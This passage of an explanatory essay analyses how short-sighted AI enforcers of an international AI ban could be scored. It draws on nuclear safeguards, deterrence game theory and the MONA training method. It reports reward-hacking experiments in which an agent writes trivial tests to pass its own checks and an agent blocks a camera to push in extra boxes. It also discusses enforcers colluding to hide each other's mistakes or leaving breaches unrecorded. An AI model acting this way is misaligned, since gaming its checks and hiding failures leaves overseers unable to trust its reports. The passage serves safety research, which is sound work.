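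Now suppose the enforcer can reduce the need by 1 with 4 units of detection work. Starting from a need of 6, it can then hold out forever, even if a breakthrough comes every period. It spends 6 units on inspections and 4 on detection, and the breakthrough only brings the need back to 6. From 7 it can't do this, because inspections leave it only 3 units. The original example therefore started with too high a need for a coalition that wants a guarantee against constant breakthroughs. Although detection is now more powerful, the highest recoverable need has fallen from 8 to 6, solely because the overseer assumes more breakthroughs.

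Control theory can give guarantees against disturbances only if they have a known limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. If each unit of need stood for a year of progress, such a discovery would take an enforcer from 7 to almost 9. Scher and colleagues warn that the next such discovery might come with little notice, and that their agreement wouldn't be robust to a kind of AI that needs far fewer chips.

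People who want to break the ban will also look for whatever the enforcer's measurements leave out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers training spread over thousands of consumer devices and concludes that, if this worked well, it would undermine the layers of verification that focus on AI chips. An overseer who estimated the need from the chip register would then see an excellent figure at the end of every period while the ban was failing. The viability kernel has a stricter version for cases with a disturbance, the *discriminating kernel*, which includes only the states from which the controller can succeed whatever the disturbance does. To compute it, the designer still has to list what the opponent might do.

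The agreement's research restrictions would make large jumps less likely. A scheme of short periods depends heavily on these restrictions, because the limit that the enforcer must meet each period is only as reliable as the assumption about how much can change before the next period.

### How nuclear inspectors chose their deadlines

Nuclear safeguards are an example of a ban enforced one period at a time. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries have promised not to make nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It measures diversion in *significant quantities*. A significant quantity is roughly the smallest amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture.

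The amounts and times below come from the IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary. "Direct-use" material, such as plutonium and uranium enriched to at least 20% uranium-235, can go into a weapon without further enrichment. "Irradiated" material has been in a reactor, which makes it intensely radioactive and harder to process.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon components | IAEA's deadline for detection |
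|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-use metal, unirradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Direct-use compounds, unirradiated | same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Direct-use material in irradiated fuel | same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Less enriched or natural uranium; thorium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 20 tonnes of thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The deadlines depend on the *conversion time*, the time a violator would need to turn nuclear material into metal components for a weapon. The IAEA aims for a detection time that roughly matches it. If inspectors visited a plutonium store only once a year, a government could take 8 kg the day after a visit and finish the components long before the next one.

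Unless the IAEA has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it also assumes that the country already has secret workshops, has tested its processes and has the non-nuclear parts of a bomb ready. Designers in robust control similarly plan for the worst disturbance within a limit. The IAEA may accept longer deadlines where it has concluded that nothing is undeclared, as it did for 75 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

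The inspectors' deadline matches the conversion time least closely for the most dangerous material. The deadline of a month is three times as long as the slowest estimate for converting plutonium metal, so even if the inspectors met it, a government with everything prepared could already have finished the components. The inspectors have a little longer than the conversion time, because it leaves out transporting the material and assembling the weapon.

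The deadlines apply to *abrupt* diversion, in which a country takes a significant quantity in a short time. To detect slow theft in small amounts, inspectors balance a facility's books over a longer accounting period, aiming to rule out the loss of one significant quantity during it. A country could still take 4 kg of plutonium in each of two periods, staying under the limit both times, and end up with 8 kg. Inspectors could catch this by adding up losses across periods, and an AI enforcer would have to do the same for slowly diverted chips.

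Even when the IAEA meets a deadline, it may not detect a violation. It plans its sampling for a 90% chance of detection where it wants a high level of assurance and 20% where it accepts a low one. It also misses some deadlines. The Washington think tank FDD (2017) reports that in 2000 the IAEA fully met its timeliness goals at 85% of facilities with direct-use material and partly met them at another 7%.

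### Who looks beyond the next inspection

After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear research, and partly near it. This was the system's best-known failure, and it had little to do with late inspections. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress, treats it as evidence of the system's limits. The periodic checks mainly covered declared material, so inspectors could have met every deadline for that material without learning much about what Iraq was building elsewhere. In the ten-unit example, this corresponds to an overseer who checks the need each period but leaves out part of what determines it.

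More frequent visits to the same buildings would not have fixed this. In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a project to improve its checks on whether countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. The project led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that give inspectors wider legal powers. Each country then had to adopt its own. At the end of 2024, 27 years later, 31 states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement still had no such protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

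Meanwhile, other people at the IAEA were redesigning the inspections. VCDNP (2024), a research centre in Vienna, distinguishes three approaches in the system's history: a facility-by-facility approach from the beginning, "integrated safeguards" from about 2000, and a "State-level concept" from 2004. Under the current State-level approach, analysts start by working out the plausible paths by which a country could acquire a significant quantity. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines detection time as the time available to detect a step on such a path, for instance from the diversion of material to the end of the path. The analysts' job is close to that of the overseer in the example, who had to work out how far things could go before it was too late, but the analysts have to do this for each country.

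The IAEA turns the results into an annual plan of inspections for each state. It also plans much further ahead. The foreword to its *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2012–2013* mentions a strategic plan for 2012 to 2023, which the safeguards department finished in August 2010. An inspector can do a good job by thinking about this month's visit, because other people plan for the next twelve years and member governments decide whether to grant new powers. A coalition could divide the work in the same way and give an AI only the inspector's part. The long-range part would then move at the speed of the IAEA and its member states, which has been slow even for nuclear technology, a much more stable field than AI.

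The arrangement also depends on inspectors being let in. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities and destroyed or badly damaged several enrichment plants. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites since, and has never let them into another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that it declared in 2025. Iran says talks on monitoring can't go ahead while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

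The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg, dates from 13 June 2025. At 60% enrichment, that would be about ten significant quantities. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA can no longer establish the uranium's quantity, form or location. The uranium is direct-use material, which has a one-month deadline, and by mid-November 2026 seventeen months had passed since that estimate.

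An overseer who scored only the period of the strikes might count the destroyed plants as a success and miss that a stockpile nobody could find remained in the next period. The overseer would also need a rule for periods when nobody can tell whether the situation is still recoverable. If "unknown" counts as a pass, the enforcer has a reason not to look very hard. If it counts as a failure, the enforcer loses reward whenever a government denies access, and might go to great lengths to keep access everywhere.

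### Detection windows in a draft AI treaty

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 has an equivalent of conversion time. With 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, a training run would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the forbidden level of 10²⁴. These figures assume the chips run at half their theoretical speed in a fast, low-precision number format. Two years leaves a comfortable margin, since each country must update its register of large chip clusters at least every 90 days.

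The margin is much smaller for hidden clusters above the limit. At the same speed per chip, about 130 H100s, which would have cost around $4 million in 2025, could finish a 10²⁴ run within the 90 days between register updates. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters of 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A cluster of 130 is close to that size, so the register cannot be the main defence against it.

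The draft allows much less time for suspected sites. Once the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, calls for an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. But the council has to agree unanimously before the 24 hours begin, and the draft sets no deadline for its decision, so a training run could finish while the two governments were still arguing about the evidence.

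The draft has a clearer rule than nuclear safeguards for cases where compliance is uncertain. If the treaty's technical staff can't be confident that a set of chips is complying, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors or some other approved method must keep confirming that they are off. This resembles the state of rest that engineers use as a terminal constraint. Similarly, a country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, so that it can't train dangerous AI afterwards. But a government that had decided to leave might not cooperate. Scher and colleagues point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

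The biggest difference from nuclear safeguards is that the time a violator needs changes much faster. The IAEA's table of conversion times is the same in its 2001 and 2022 glossaries, so deadlines based on it could stay the same for decades. In contrast, 16 H100s now need two years to reach the capability of today's 10²⁴ run. If algorithms keep cutting the required computation to a third every year, that time would fall to eight months after one year, 81 days after two and 27 days after three. After two years, even a cluster small enough to be legal could reach that capability between two updates of the register.

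The treaty's review conferences also take place every three years, so the draft gives the head of the technical staff a faster way to act. In an urgent case, this official can change the computing thresholds or the permitted cluster size immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, where each member has a veto, approves it. The long-range work thus falls to a technical body that tests new models to see how far algorithms have advanced, and to two governments that have to agree on a response.

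Even prompt agreement would help only up to a point. To preserve the original two-year margin against progress at that pace, the coalition would have to cut the permitted cluster from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, fewer than 2 after two years and less than one chip after three. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. Until someone used one for a forbidden run, every register could be accurate and every inspection could find no violations, as in period 3 of the example.

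## Deterrence when the enforcer does not value the future

Registers, inspections and power cuts are used against people who try to break the ban. A ban also depends on deterring others from trying, by making them expect punishment. Punishing people for a forbidden training run does not undo it, so the benefit comes later, when others see the punishment and decide not to try.

Suppose a company has finished a forbidden run, and the enforcer can either seize its chips or leave it alone. Seizing them costs the enforcer 2 points this month, for the effort and disruption, and saves it 1 point in every later month because other companies take fright. After a year the enforcer is 10 points ahead. But an enforcer that counts only this month compares −2 with 0 and leaves the company alone. If it discounts by γ per month, the later savings are worth

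γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

which exceeds 2 only when γ is above 2/3. At 0.99 the savings are worth 99 points, and at 0.5 only 1.

Other companies can make the same calculation. If they know that the enforcer considers only the current month, they will expect no punishment, and the threat will immediately stop deterring them. In the ten-unit example, by contrast, neglected detection work took several periods to cause a breach.

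### The chain-store paradox

Lengthening the episode doesn't make the enforcer punish violations. Suppose its reward adds up over a calendar year, so that a punishment in January has eleven months to produce enough obedience to be worthwhile. In December, no later month counts, so the enforcer won't punish, and companies will break the ban that month whatever happened before. A punishment in November therefore can't increase obedience in December, so the enforcer won't punish in November either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to January.

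The economist Reinhard Selten published this argument in 1978, using the example of a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both sides. The chain's only reason to fight is to scare off later rivals. There are none after the last town, so it would share the market there. Fighting in the town before that therefore could not deter the last rival, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that, by this reasoning, a rival who had watched the chain fight in every previous town would still expect it to share the next one. Dilmé and Kolb (2025), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, recount that Selten himself found the prediction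 implausible.

The argument that deterrence fails depends on there being a last town. Milgrom and Roberts show that with an endless series of rivals, a believable threat to fight is one possible equilibrium among many (an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone). A far-sighted enforcer of a permanent ban is in that position. But if its work is divided into episodes, each episode has a last period, and the argument can apply within it.

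Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, avoided the paradox for a finite series of towns by assuming that rivals see a small chance that the chain is "tough", meaning that it would rather fight than share even if no other towns existed. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, since sharing a single market would reveal that it isn't tough and every later rival would enter.

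Even a slight suspicion that the chain is tough can deter most rivals. Suppose a rival gains as much from a shared market as it would lose in a price war. The last rival stays out only if it thinks the chance that the chain is tough is above 1/2. For the second-to-last rival, the threshold is only 1/4, because an ordinary chain will bluff often enough to raise the overall chance of a fight to 1/2. The threshold halves with each additional rival still to come, so with ten left it is 1 in 1,024. A one-in-a-thousand suspicion of toughness keeps out everyone except the last few. Milgrom and Roberts got a similar result by assuming that rivals suspect the chain follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting.

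None of this helps a myopic enforcer, because the ordinary chain bluffs only to keep rivals out of later towns. Kreps and Wilson note that a chain which discounts the future heavily enough gives in to the first rival. Rivals then stay out only if they think the probability that the chain is tough is above 1/2, however many towns remain. Dilmé and Kolb give the general condition under which fighting can be worthwhile. With a cost of 2 and a saving of 1, that condition gives the same threshold of 2/3 as above. A myopic enforcer would therefore have to convince companies that it was probably tough, whereas a far-sighted one could deter them even if they thought it was almost certainly a bluffer.

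The coalition might try to keep the enforcer's short-sightedness secret. Dilmé and Kolb study what happens when public evidence about the chain's true type arrives after every round, as leaks and test results would for an AI. Deterrence can still work if the evidence is weak enough or the chain loses little enough by fighting. Otherwise, a chain with a poor enough initial reputation faces a rival in the first round, no matter how many rounds lie ahead. Audits by several suspicious governments would probably produce a lot of evidence about an AI.

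### Short terms that overlap

Human institutions enforce rules for longer than any of their members serve. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) argues that an organisation with no end date gives even members who will leave it a reason to cooperate more. It also helps to stagger departures. In the model in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (Kim and Morooka, 2023), each player serves a fixed term and one leaves at regular intervals, so a newcomer always works beside others who are further through their terms.

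Suppose three AI enforcers jointly enforce a ban. Each serves for three months, and the coalition replaces one every month. An enforcer loses 2 points by carrying out a punishment, but each of the three gains 1 point because fewer people break the ban for the rest of that month. Acting alone, an enforcer would lose a point overall by punishing. The three therefore follow a rule that each punishes in its first two months and rests in its third. If anyone shirks, all punishment stops for good.

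| An enforcer that… | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does its share | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| shirks in month 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| shirks in month 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each enforcer is better off doing its share, even though none gives any weight to what happens after it leaves. Cooperation does not unravel in the last month because the understanding already excuses whoever is about to leave, and the others keep working so that they will be excused in their own last month. Cremer similarly finds that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks.

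Each enforcer still has to value its whole term. One that counted only the current month would compare 0 with 1 and shirk at once. If enforcers discount future months, the scheme needs a monthly discount factor γ of at least about 0.71. Overlap therefore makes up for short terms, but not for horizons shorter than the term. A designer could train each enforcer on episodes as long as its term. If the training worked as intended, three-month horizons would be enough to uphold a permanent threat.

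Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proves a much more general result. Players with finite lives can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if they live and overlap for long enough. Kandori assumes no discounting, but Kim and Morooka report that the result also holds for discount factors close to 1.

Newcomers also need to know what happened before they arrived, or they can't tell whether the understanding still holds. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, studied transfers between generations and found that even mild gaps in this knowledge rule out any arrangement in which everyone follows a definite plan. Plans with a random element can work, but only if preferences are exactly as the model assumes. In Yoon (2001), *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited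 Observability*, newcomers see only recent history, which makes cooperation impossible in certain classes of games. AI enforcers could start work with a complete record, which few human recruits get. But the enforcers would write much of that record themselves, and any that shirked would have a strong incentive to leave that out.

People don't cooperate in this way as readily as the theorems allow. In the laboratory game reported in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998), players failed to use the overlap between generations. Recommending that they cooperate until somebody defected did not solve the problem, because some players defected regardless. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared two-member organisations that replaced one member at a time with others that replaced both together. It found at best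 weak evidence that overlap helps. Newcomers responded to the organisation's history, but not enough to raise cooperation much.

The best evidence in favour comes from outside the laboratory. *On the Mechanics of Human Cooperation* (Kandori and Obayashi, 2014) describes a community union whose changing membership closely resembles the model. It has resolved about 3,000 labour disputes, although members can observe very little of what others do. One successful union can't show how often such arrangements fail, and nobody knows whether AI enforcers would behave more like the union members or the laboratory players.

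### Selling a good name

Overlap gives an enforcer a reason to work until shortly before it leaves. In commerce, the chance to sell a reputation can extend that reason to the last day. Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, uses this to address the well-known problem that people stop working for their reputations as they near retirement. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, laid the theoretical basis by attaching the reputation to the firm's name, which can outlive any owner, instead of to the person who earned it.

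Suppose someone owns the chain store for a single year and cares about nothing later. A price war costs 2 this year and gives the chain's name a fearsome reputation that brings in 1 every year from then on. If the interest rate is 10%, a buyer will pay 10 for that reputation, because a year later the buyer will have earned 1 and can resell it for 10. So the present owner spends 2 and receives 10. No owner plans more than a year ahead, but the sale price includes the value of all later years, so whether fighting is profitable depends on the market's interest rate rather than the owner's patience. At 50% interest the reputation would sell for only 2 and fighting would just break even. That rate corresponds to a discount factor of 2/3, which is also the threshold for an enforcer that keeps its post forever.

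Short ownership can deter rivals better than long ownership. *Reputation and entry deterrence under short-run ownership of a firm* (Aoyagi, 1996) considers a firm in which only the current owner knows how much aggression costs. In the equilibrium it describes, each short-run owner in turn acts aggressively, however much it costs. A single long-run owner with the same discount factor and high costs would tolerate entry in every period.

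How well the sale price works as an incentive depends on what buyers and customers know. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, assumes that customers can't see when a firm changes hands, which guarantees that names are actively traded. But there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy the good names. Filipovich (2000) finds that with imperfectly informed buyers and a finite number of generations, trade in names does not improve the quality of what people buy and can make it worse.

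Unlike a shop owner, an AI enforcer has no business to sell, but the overseer could give it a similar incentive by adding an end-of-period value to each month's score. This value would estimate what the enforcer's reputation will be worth after that month. A mistaken estimate would distort the enforcer's work, as a mistaken sale price distorts a shop owner's.

### Getting a short-sighted AI to punish

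A coalition could instead reward the enforcer for punishing, without relying on reputation. Suppose a quiet month earns the enforcer 1 point, a month with a violation earns it nothing, and punishing still loses it 2 points. A bonus of 2.5 points for each punishment leaves it 0.5 points ahead, so it will punish even if it counts only this month. It still prefers a quiet month, which earns more. Unlike a bluff, this rule works better when the coalition publishes it, because companies that know about the bonus can predict the punishment.

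But the cost of punishing varies, so a flat bonus makes the enforcer too harsh on weak actors and too lenient towards strong ones. If a small start-up costs only 1 to punish, the enforcer gains 1.5 by punishing its violation, which is more than it earns from a quiet month. It then has a reason to treat a clerical slip as a violation, or to allow a violation it could have prevented. A government that costs 4 to punish goes unpunished. Raising the bonus to 5 would make punishing the government worthwhile, but it would also make over-punishing everyone else far more profitable.

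The tough chain in Kreps and Wilson's model has better preferences. It prefers having no rival to a price war, and a price war to sharing the market. The overseer can copy this by replacing the bonus with a penalty, say of 5 points, for leaving a proven violation unpunished. Punishing the start-up then scores −1 and punishing the government −4. Both are better than the −5 for not punishing but worse than a quiet month, so the enforcer never gains from a violation. It does gain from not finding one, since an unproven violation is scored as a quiet month, so the coalition would have to give detection and the judgement of guilt to someone else.

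An enforcer that always punishes may also meet an opponent that never yields. In a second model, Kreps and Wilson give the rival a reputation to protect too, and both sides keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give way. If both really are tough, neither gives way. Since the draft treaty's penalties go as far as forcible disruption, an endless contest with a major power could be catastrophic. The coalition could cap the penalties, but then they wouldn't deter anyone who could bear the maximum. It would also need to resist waiving the rule whenever punishment was inconvenient, so somebody in the coalition would still have to value the future.

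Overlapping terms avoid a fixed bonus but carry a danger that follows directly from Kandori's theorem. In the theorem, "mutually beneficial" means beneficial to the players, and the overseer isn't one of them. Three enforcers that can sustain an understanding to punish violators could also sustain one to hide each other's mistakes. Longer terms and fuller records would make both kinds of understanding more stable. Cooperation between one agent's successive episodes raises a similar worry.

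Physical prevention reduces the need for deterrence. If locked chips can't be used for a large run, or the enforcer cuts the power halfway through, the violator gets nothing, and the enforcer benefits from stopping the run in the same month it makes the effort. Suppose a company would gain 10 from a finished run and lose 10 if punished. It is deterred only if it thinks the chance of punishment is at least 1/2. If physical controls reduce the run's chance of finishing to 1/10, the expected gain falls to 1, and a 1/11 chance of punishment is enough to deter the company.

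Prevention can't fully replace punishment. If a failed attempt goes unpunished, the company can try again every month, and with a one-in-ten chance each time, it has a 72% chance of finishing at least one run within a year. Locks and power switches also don't reach hidden clusters or consumer computers. They take years to design and install, and they give whoever runs them control over much of the world's computing.

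The most workable arrangement for an enforcer that cares only about the current month is probably physical prevention, backed by a fixed penalty for each proven attempt. Both give the enforcer a reason to act now, and a modest penalty is enough to deter a violator who gains little from trying. But someone who plans further ahead has to install the barriers beforehand and keep the penalties in force afterwards.

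## Scoring a period by what happens after it ends

An enforcer that counts only the current year will still prepare for later years if preparing raises this year's score. The limit of 8 in the ten-unit example has this effect, and so does the sale price of a reputation, because both put a value on the situation at the end of a period. The overseer can base that value on a forecast or wait to see what happens.

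### Three scoring rules

Suppose the enforcer runs a sensor network that is sound, worn or dead. It catches every violator and scores 1 point a year unless the network is dead, in which case it catches none and scores nothing. Upkeep keeps a sound network sound but subtracts 0.2 points a year from the enforcer's score. Without upkeep, a sound network becomes worn after a year. A worn network goes dead a year later, and nobody can repair or replace it.

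If the overseer scores only the record within the year, upkeep earns 0.8 points and neglect earns 1. The enforcer therefore neglects the network, and violators get through from the third year on.

The overseer could instead add a forecast of the ban's prospects to the score at the end of the year, or wait and count later results toward that year's score. The table compares the three rules, using a discount factor of 0.9 a year. A sound network is then worth 8 points, because 0.8 points a year forever, discounted, adds up to 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. A worn network is worth 1 point and a dead one 0.

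| What the overseer scores | Upkeep | Neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Record within the year | 0.8 | 1 |
| Record plus an exact forecast | 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 |
| Record plus later results | 0.8 + 0.72 + 0.648 + … = 8 | 1 + 0.9 + 0 + … = 1.9 |

The forecast and the later results give the same totals here, assuming that later enforcers also do their upkeep. But only 65% of the 8 points arrive within ten years, and 90% within 22 years, which is too slow for developers to train an agent on. Simulating those decades would be faster, but the scores would then depend on how well the simulation predicted what smugglers and governments do.

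Real results are also a poor guide when breaches are rare, since even a mediocre enforcer will probably go a decade without one. The overseer of a permanent ban would therefore have to base most of a period's score on forecasts, perhaps after waiting a year or two for early results.

### The Bellman equation

The figure of 8 satisfies an equation that the American mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. The equation states that the value of a situation is the most an agent can get by adding this period's reward to the discounted value of the situation that comes next. In symbols,

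V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

where s is the present state, a is an action, r(s, a) is the reward for taking that action in that state, s′ is the next state, and E means the average over whatever chance may bring.

V appears on both sides, but one can find it by *value iteration*, which starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each round adds one year of foresight. In the first round, the sound network gets a value of 1 from neglect, the best score with one year to go. In the second, neglect is still best and gives 1.9. In the third, upkeep gives 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.51, which beats the 1.9 from neglect. The value reaches about 5.4 after ten rounds and approaches 8 with further rounds. An enforcer would therefore maintain the network if it planned three years ahead, but not if it planned only one or two.

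But an enforcer that is scored on r + γV, with the exact V, only has to plan for one year. V is the value of the best possible plan from the next state onwards, so the action with the highest score this year is also the first step of the best long-range plan. The same is true in every later year, so an agent that looks one step ahead acts just like a long-range optimiser, except that they may break ties differently. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, proves a version of this result for an ideal overseer.

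The forecast often doesn't need to be exact. In the sensor example, the enforcer will do its upkeep as long as the overseer values a sound network at least 0.23 points above a worn one. The true difference is 7 points, so a very poor forecast would be enough. The overseer also doesn't need to know the best way to run a ban. Farquhar and colleagues show that if the value reflects how well some expert would do from each state, an agent that maximises the score does at least as well as the expert. An overseer who could estimate how well a human inspectorate would do could therefore get an enforcer at least as good as that inspectorate.

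An exact value solves the problem of neglect, but it also brings back whatever people feared from a long-range optimiser. If the surest way to keep the ban is to seize every chip factory on Earth, a state in which the factories have been seized gets a high value, and a one-year enforcer with the exact V will seize them just as a long-range optimiser would. The enforcer's safety therefore depends less on how far ahead it looks than on where the value comes from and who can influence it.

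### MONA and its theorem

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent gets no credit for any later reward. The overseer may think about the action for as long as it likes, and may ask the agent to explain it, but must not base the approval on what the action actually leads to.

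In a post accompanying the paper, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish between foresight that comes from the reward and foresight that comes from optimisation. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to the actions that made them possible, so it can discover long plans that no person understands. MONA leaves all the foresight to the overseer. The agent can still learn actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer could see why they might help.

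The aim is to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. A *multi-step* hack needs at least two steps that don't achieve the high score on their own, such as disabling a sensor and then doing what the sensor was meant to detect. Farquhar and colleagues think these hacks are more dangerous than single-step ones and harder to spot, because early steps can undermine the checks on later steps or lead to situations that no human has seen before.

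Their main theorem concerns *control incentives*. An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly could raise the agent's score. To find these incentives, one draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An incentive exists if and only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through the thing to be controlled, to something that counts towards the agent's score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward until the end of the episode. With MONA, they run only through the next state, the immediate reward and the approval.

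Training would give a MONA enforcer with one-year steps no incentive to affect what the sensors report in five years, but the enforcer would still have an incentive to affect the situation at the end of this year and the overseer's opinion of it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this includes an incentive to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. They also don't guarantee that a MONA agent will avoid multi-step hacks, since it might set one up by accident while doing something that scores well immediately.

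### Writing tests and blocking cameras

One experiment let an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, influence how its work was judged. The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. The researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length.

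The researchers used the same scores for ordinary reinforcement learning and for MONA. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the program's score to the tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. Asked to sort a list of numbers, for example, it wrote the same test ten times with a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA agent scored lower than the ordinary agent on the tests that counted during training, but higher on tests the researchers had kept back.

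An enforcer that drafts its own inspection standards would be in a similar position. If it got credit for later results, it would gain by choosing standards that are accurate but easy to meet. Under MONA it would gain nothing from easy standards unless the overseer liked them. However, MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, an agent could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, though the penalty for length meant it gained nothing by doing so.

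The second experiment used a toy 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points for each step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates for neural-network agents from DeepMind's released data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, it learned to stop. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than making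 the agent less likely to come across the hack.

The approval in this experiment came from an ideal agent that always put a single box in the hole. The researchers calculated how well that agent would do from each state and used the result as the overseer's forecast. They then varied how many steps ahead the trained agent optimised and how much random error the forecast contained. The trained agent blocked the camera more often with longer horizons, but it needed a longer horizon to do the job well when the forecast was noisier. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

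Without a forecast, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked the reward less than with a very noisy forecast. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, so that the hack took more steps, longer horizons became safe. An enforcer's designers could use this to choose a safe horizon if they knew how many steps the shortest dangerous plan took, but they would have to guess that number. A longer horizon also doesn't always improve performance. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

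Even when MONA works, it can miss good plans, because an overseer can't approve of a good plan that it doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA would have had great difficulty finding that move. They did not recommend the method for the AI systems of 2025, but presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

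### Approval from simulated outcomes

An overseer that doubts its own foresight may want to check where an action leads before approving it. In an experiment with loan decisions, multi-step reward hacking returned when the researchers computed approval from simulated outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. Their ranking, applied to a ban, is roughly as follows, from safest to least safe.

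1. The overseer asks whether the action would help if people had to run the ban themselves from then on.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the enforcer carries on, without watching what the enforcer does next.
3. The overseer leaves the prediction to a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. People run the ban in a simulation, starting from the situation the action produces, and the overseer scores the result.
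5. The enforcer itself runs the ban in the simulation.
6. The overseer waits for the real results, which makes the method the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be the right choice in many cases, and they used that kind of approval in their main experiments. The first option is safer but restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out.

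The third option looks attractive for a ban because a prediction market might forecast the ban's prospects better than any official. The post by Farquhar and colleagues includes such markets among the acceptable sources of approval. The paper is more cautious, because a market can predict that a hack will succeed without revealing that it is a hack. Suppose traders bet on whether the official record will show a breach in the next ten years. If they notice that the enforcer has arranged for breaches to go unrecorded, they will bet on a clean record. That raises the price of a clean record, and the overseer rewards the enforcer for the increase.

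Designers could also train a second AI to give the approval. Heath tried this in the camera world, using simple statistical models to estimate how likely an action was to belong to good behaviour or to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval.

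We can learn little from this result. Heath's training runs had at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original experiments, and he ran most configurations only once. He points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. The poor performance may come from the short training rather than from the trained approval. Heath thinks longer runs might produce either a more competent agent or a return of the hacking.

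### Ngo and Shah on approval and reward

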